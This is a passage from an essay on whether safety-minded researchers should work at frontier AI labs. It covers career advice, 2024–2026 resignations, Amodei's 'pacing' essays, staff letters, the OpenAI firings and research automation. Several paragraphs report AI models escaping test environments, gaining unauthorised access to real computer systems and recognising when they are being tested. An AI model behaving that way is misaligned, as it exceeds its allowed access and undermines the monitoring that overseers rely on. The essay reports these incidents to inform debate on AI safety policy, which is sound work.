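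Another commenter accused Rogero of selective fatalism, arguing that if the labs have even a 20% chance of building aligned superintelligence, a new employee who raised it to 20.01% would have done something incredible. A reader who defended Rogero supposed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of success if they had enough time. On that assumption, the employee would have done net harm if they also shortened timelines enough to cut the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

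That figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and either one is enough. The extra 0.01 points at the labs matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points to humanity's overall chance. A loss to the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the labs fail, so a loss of 0.0025 points cancels the gain. If the nonprofits had only a 20% chance, the loss would have to be four times as large. Assuming that either effort is enough favors the nonprofits, because a solution found outside the labs still has to reach whoever builds the superintelligence.

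The commenter who had complained of fatalism thought this exchange had exposed the real disagreement. The advice to avoid labs rests on the premise that the labs will fail at alignment while others could succeed. Many people who fear extinction don't accept that premise, though the advice is often presented as common sense for anyone who shares their fear. The commenter expected successful alignment to look much like ordinary deep learning research, which is a strong reason to work where the best models are, unless Soares is right about serial research.

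### Advice with conditions

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has never given a flat yes or no on whether to work at a leading AI lab. In June 2023 it told readers that "many roles" at these labs had high potential to reduce risk. It revised this advice in August 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs (Koehler, 2024). The revised version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) refers to "some roles" instead, and warns that the hope of influencing a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

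80,000 Hours favours technical safety research, some governance jobs, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security, such as protecting models from theft. It thinks these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. Its advice is stricter than Soares's request because it recommends against most other jobs, including sales, communications and human resources, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership.

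Applicants should also ask whether the company acknowledges catastrophic risk and backs its promises with money, and whether they themselves can resist social pressure. 80,000 Hours doesn't accept "someone else would take the job anyway" as a good excuse, partly because the person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up.

It gives one example of influence from inside the industry. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" that set out safety measures for increasingly capable models, and this seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But a company can weaken a voluntary policy when competition gets fiercer, so the spread of these policies is only modest evidence of safer behaviour. 80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities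 and won clarifications and commitments. This is a real result, but a much smaller one than slowing the company down.

### A researcher who joined

Joe Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems seeking power. In November 2025 he announced that he would join Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepted much of the case against the company. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to try.

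He joined because he thought he was unusually well suited to this work and would learn how frontier development happens in practice. He also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since it can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and push for better regulation. He was less sure of this than he would like to be, and was wary of any plan that relied on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. But he didn't think his choice depended on whether Anthropic's overall effect was good, because a person can do good at an organisation that does harm overall.

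Carlsmith also answered the argument that safety researchers should focus on restraining AI development from outside. He supported restraint, but thought the extra time would be useful mainly if somebody also learned how to make AI safe. He had no good answer to the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

A critic wrote that the post read like a full justification for *not* joining, and that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working for an international treaty. Another reader thought Carlsmith just weighed the objections differently. The critic is right that Carlsmith's pessimism makes the alternatives more attractive. But Carlsmith had said that he was unsure about them and would not explain his reasoning on them, so readers can't check the comparison his decision depends on.

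### Two years at a lab

Many people have a simpler plan, which is to work at a lab for a while, learn what they can, and leave for something more useful. The argument for this depends on career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings from one job that make later work more effective. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Her career shows that the plan can work, although one example can't establish how often it does.

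An engineer might spend two years building a lab's training systems, intending to move to a safety nonprofit afterward. They would gain experience with the best models, a well-known name on their CV, substantial savings, and colleagues who may later run important projects. But their work at the lab would probably speed up AI development.

80,000 Hours quoted an anonymous adviser who argued that this harm is tiny. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add only a six-thousandth. This probably understates the harm, since most of those authors weren't at the frontier and an engineer at a leading lab belongs to a much smaller group. 80,000 Hours was wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical work.

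The plan also depends on AGI being far enough away. Suppose the two years at the lab make the engineer 50% more effective, and the engineer could otherwise have started useful safety work at once. If AGI is ten years away, the remaining eight years are worth twelve ordinary years, two more than the engineer would have had by starting at once. If AGI is five years away, the remaining three years are worth only four and a half, so starting at once would have been better. The two options are equal at six years, or somewhat later if the lab job does harm. People who expect AGI soon therefore have the least to gain from building career capital, although they are often the most worried.

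Leaving can mean giving up shares. Suppose the lab grants the engineer $1 million in shares, which become theirs in equal parts over four years. Leaving after two years means giving up $500,000, or $1.5 million if the share price has tripled. The engineer may therefore find it hardest to leave when the company is moving fastest. If they keep shares after leaving, a government or an independent testing group may also doubt their impartiality.

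Confidentiality terms may prevent the engineer from using some of what they learned. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith called bad. Anthropic has since stopped using and enforcing them.

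Loyalty is harder to measure. The engineer's friends may come to work at the same company, and the engineer's views may drift towards those of colleagues. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep friends and sources of ideas outside the company, and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. Carlsmith similarly planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably, and agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. If he could not write as much in public as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

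The engineer could write down a leaving date and some warning signs before starting. The plan is failing if the date passes and they are staying only for the next batch of shares, or if their spending has grown until they could not live on a nonprofit salary. It is also failing if the company has moved them to work they would have refused at the start, or if they worry less about AI but can't name the argument or evidence that changed their mind. The last sign is the hardest for the engineer to notice, so it would help to ask a friend outside the company to watch for it.

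## Researchers who left and researchers who stayed, 2024 to 2026

Several well-known researchers resigned from frontier labs over safety between 2024 and 2026, but few had been doing the work that Soares asked people to stop. Most worked on safety or policy, and left because they could not do that work properly or no longer trusted their employer. The clearest public case of a capabilities researcher refusing to continue came in September 2026.

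### Safety staff who left

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar research. His move shifted alignment research from one frontier lab to another and did not directly reduce capabilities work.

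Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let him keep the shares. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to tolerate criticism about risks and set up anonymous ways to report them.

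Leike ran a prominent team and still could not get the resources he wanted, which counts against relying on influence from inside. Kokotajlo's refusal helped change a company policy, but only after he had left and reporters had taken an interest. Exit contracts are also much easier for a company to change than the speed of its research.

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, fits neither group well. Global News reported in *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he had hoped to at the company. He feared a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

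### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This was capabilities work, which makes Coxon the closest public match to the people Soares addressed in 2023. Moving to alignment research would have met Soares's request, but Coxon went further and was leaving the industry altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

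Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

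That belief is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. Coxon answered that a private company should not make this decision alone, whatever its rivals do. He also urged other researchers to reconsider their work and to "call for different conditions", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Meanwhile the models were getting harder to monitor, and he said their ability to recognise when researchers were testing them was a daily fact of the job. Soares's post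 was not among the reasons he gave Axios.

Events that summer had made these fears more concrete. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Soares and two co-authors wrote in their review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. They criticised the company for admitting little until the end of July.

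### What he gave up, and what his critics said

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff have to stay for six before any shares vest, so he left without any Anthropic shares. The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so his grant could have been worth a great deal. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's shareholdings weaken the suggestion some people made at the time that his resignation was a marketing ploy. He had no Anthropic shares to profit from, and a warning about both companies could easily have lowered the value of his OpenAI shares. His shareholdings don't show that he was right about the danger.

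In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios it was four months, and Bremmer's figure also leaves out his time at OpenAI, which was most of his career in the field. But Bremmer's doubt has some force about Anthropic, because four months is a short time to judge a company's habits.

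Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do, though he had said a little. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that the remedy might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Coxon did not say in the quoted post who would enforce the ban or what would end it.

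The resignation's direct effect on timelines was probably tiny. In the earlier example, a lab's pace grows with the square root of its staff, so one departure out of 1,000 delays a five-year project by about 22 hours if nobody fills the vacancy. If the resignation mattered, it was mainly through its effect on the people who heard about it.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

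Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, replied in a personal capacity. Nolan reported that Marks believed senior staff at AI companies worry more than junior ones. Marks also thought that commercial pressure and distrust of rivals stopped the companies from holding back, and that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

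Stanciuc saw Coxon and Hubinger as responding differently to the same trap. Both believe that the risk is real and that if a lab stops, somebody less worried will take the lead. Unlike Hubinger, Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to keep working.

The comparison leaves out the kind of work the two men did. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, which Soares exempted from his request, so someone who accepts the request can consistently think Coxon was right to stop and Hubinger is right to stay. Rogero, who also advises against safety jobs at the labs, would disagree. A harder case for Soares is the Anthropic capabilities employee who in 2025 estimated about a 25% chance that their work was a horrible mistake, and continued doing it.

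The episode also bears on the dispute between 307th and the commenters who thought researchers gain credibility by keeping away from the labs. Coxon could speak without his employer's approval and with less money at stake. But his claims about what people inside Anthropic believed were much more convincing once people there confirmed them, which nobody could have done if every worried employee had already left.

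paddo credits these replies with making the first post spread. It had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so a warning about AI companies reached an audience that already disliked them.

Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to both true and false claims, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. Hubinger's estimate is better evidence of what informed people believe, but it is still a personal judgement.

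Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned.

### Amodei's response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after the resignation. He argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up, though he expected that progress would still seem fast.

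In an interview for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted. paddo was less impressed. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but they agreed only on the diagnosis. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on capability improvements, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

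It is unclear how much the resignation influenced the essay. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months, and another senior figure had already spoken up. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, or how many people paid attention, without changing what he thought.

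OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow.

The early evidence of a slowdown is weak. On 5 November an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A company can speed up for a while after deciding to slow down, because work already under way takes time to finish. But in November the evidence still favoured acceleration over a slowdown.

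That month Amodei also explained why he had stayed in the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and is not a fixed probability like a roll of the dice. He thought that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how each of them does so matters enormously.

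This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats the risk as fixed, but Soares does not. He thinks the builders do not know enough for their care to be effective, and two of Amodei's senior researchers had just given that view some support. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, its good choices can reduce misuse and catch some failures early, but it is unclear how much they reduce the risk Soares fears most.

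### Collective action from inside

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs (more than 1,100 in some reports) took a different course from Coxon's by signing a letter that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment.

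The letter is a better answer to the objection about rival developers than a resignation is. One lab that slows down may simply lose its lead, but a government can in principle slow every lab in its territory at once. Slowing foreign developers would still require an international agreement. The signatories also kept their jobs, so they kept the influence that 307th and others had valued.

The signatories also kept doing all of their work. A strike by 1,300 people would have delayed research immediately, but their signatures could delay it only if someone else acted. The letter showed wide agreement that a slowdown might be necessary, among people who could have begun one themselves but were unwilling to do so alone. Some of the people who run the companies signed it too, so it was not simply staff putting pressure on their employers.

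Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated the summer's incidents. This is some evidence that staff can influence their companies from inside. But the pauses were narrow, and OpenAI said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable release at the time. The Trump administration resisted moves to rein in AI development.

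By November, Jurkovic thought that persuading the labs to slow down without government involvement was among the most promising ways to avoid catastrophe (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026). The slowdown would have to come within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic wanted lab employees to give outside assessors as much access and staff time as they needed to investigate incidents and lay the technical groundwork for a pause. Outsiders would struggle to do this work without help from people who had stayed at the labs.

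### The firings at OpenAI

People can lose their jobs for cooperating with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

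The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

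Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid. But OpenAI writes those rules and decides when someone has broken them. Even if it applied them fairly here, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. This is a problem for any plan that depends on staff staying so they can be candid with outsiders. The case is less relevant to Soares's request, because the three worked on safety and did not leave by choice.

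### When agents do the research

The arguments of 2023 were based on the assumption that a lab needs people to do its research, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

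If agents can do much of a researcher's job, a refusal may withhold less. How much less depends on what limits the lab's progress. Suppose, more simply than in the earlier example, that a lab's pace is proportional to the research it does, and that its 100 researchers spend 46% of their time on work that agents can now do alone, and 54% on work that still needs a person. (This borrows OpenAI's figure for illustration. A success rate on tasks of one length is not the same as a share of a whole job.)

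If the lab has only enough computing power for the research it did before, 54 people can now do all the human work, and the other 46 could resign without slowing anything down. But if the lab can use as much research as its staff produce, all 100 people move to the work that needs a person, and the lab goes about 1.85 times as fast. One departure then slows it by about 1%, as it did before, but the delay is shorter in days because a project that used to take five years now takes about 2.7.

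Even with automation, refusing to do capabilities work can have an effect while people remain the bottleneck. Automation could make a few of them harder to replace, if they do the work that agents do worst. Refusing would lose its effect only as agents took over that work too.

Jurkovic expects AI to automate and accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, based partly on an assessment that METR made inside Anthropic. Jurkovic also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that the current speed-up matches the one predicted for around March 2027 in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with colleagues after leaving OpenAI. On that estimate, events are a few months ahead of a forecast that many readers thought extreme.

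If so, people who hope to slow a lab by refusing to work have less time than they may think. In 2023 a commenter told Samoylov that a strike would get people fired, but might achieve something in a year or two. By late 2026 waiting had a disadvantage, since each improvement in the agents makes it easier for a lab to carry on without the strikers. Automation weakens a public warning like Coxon's less, although a lab that needs fewer researchers will also have fewer people who can give one.
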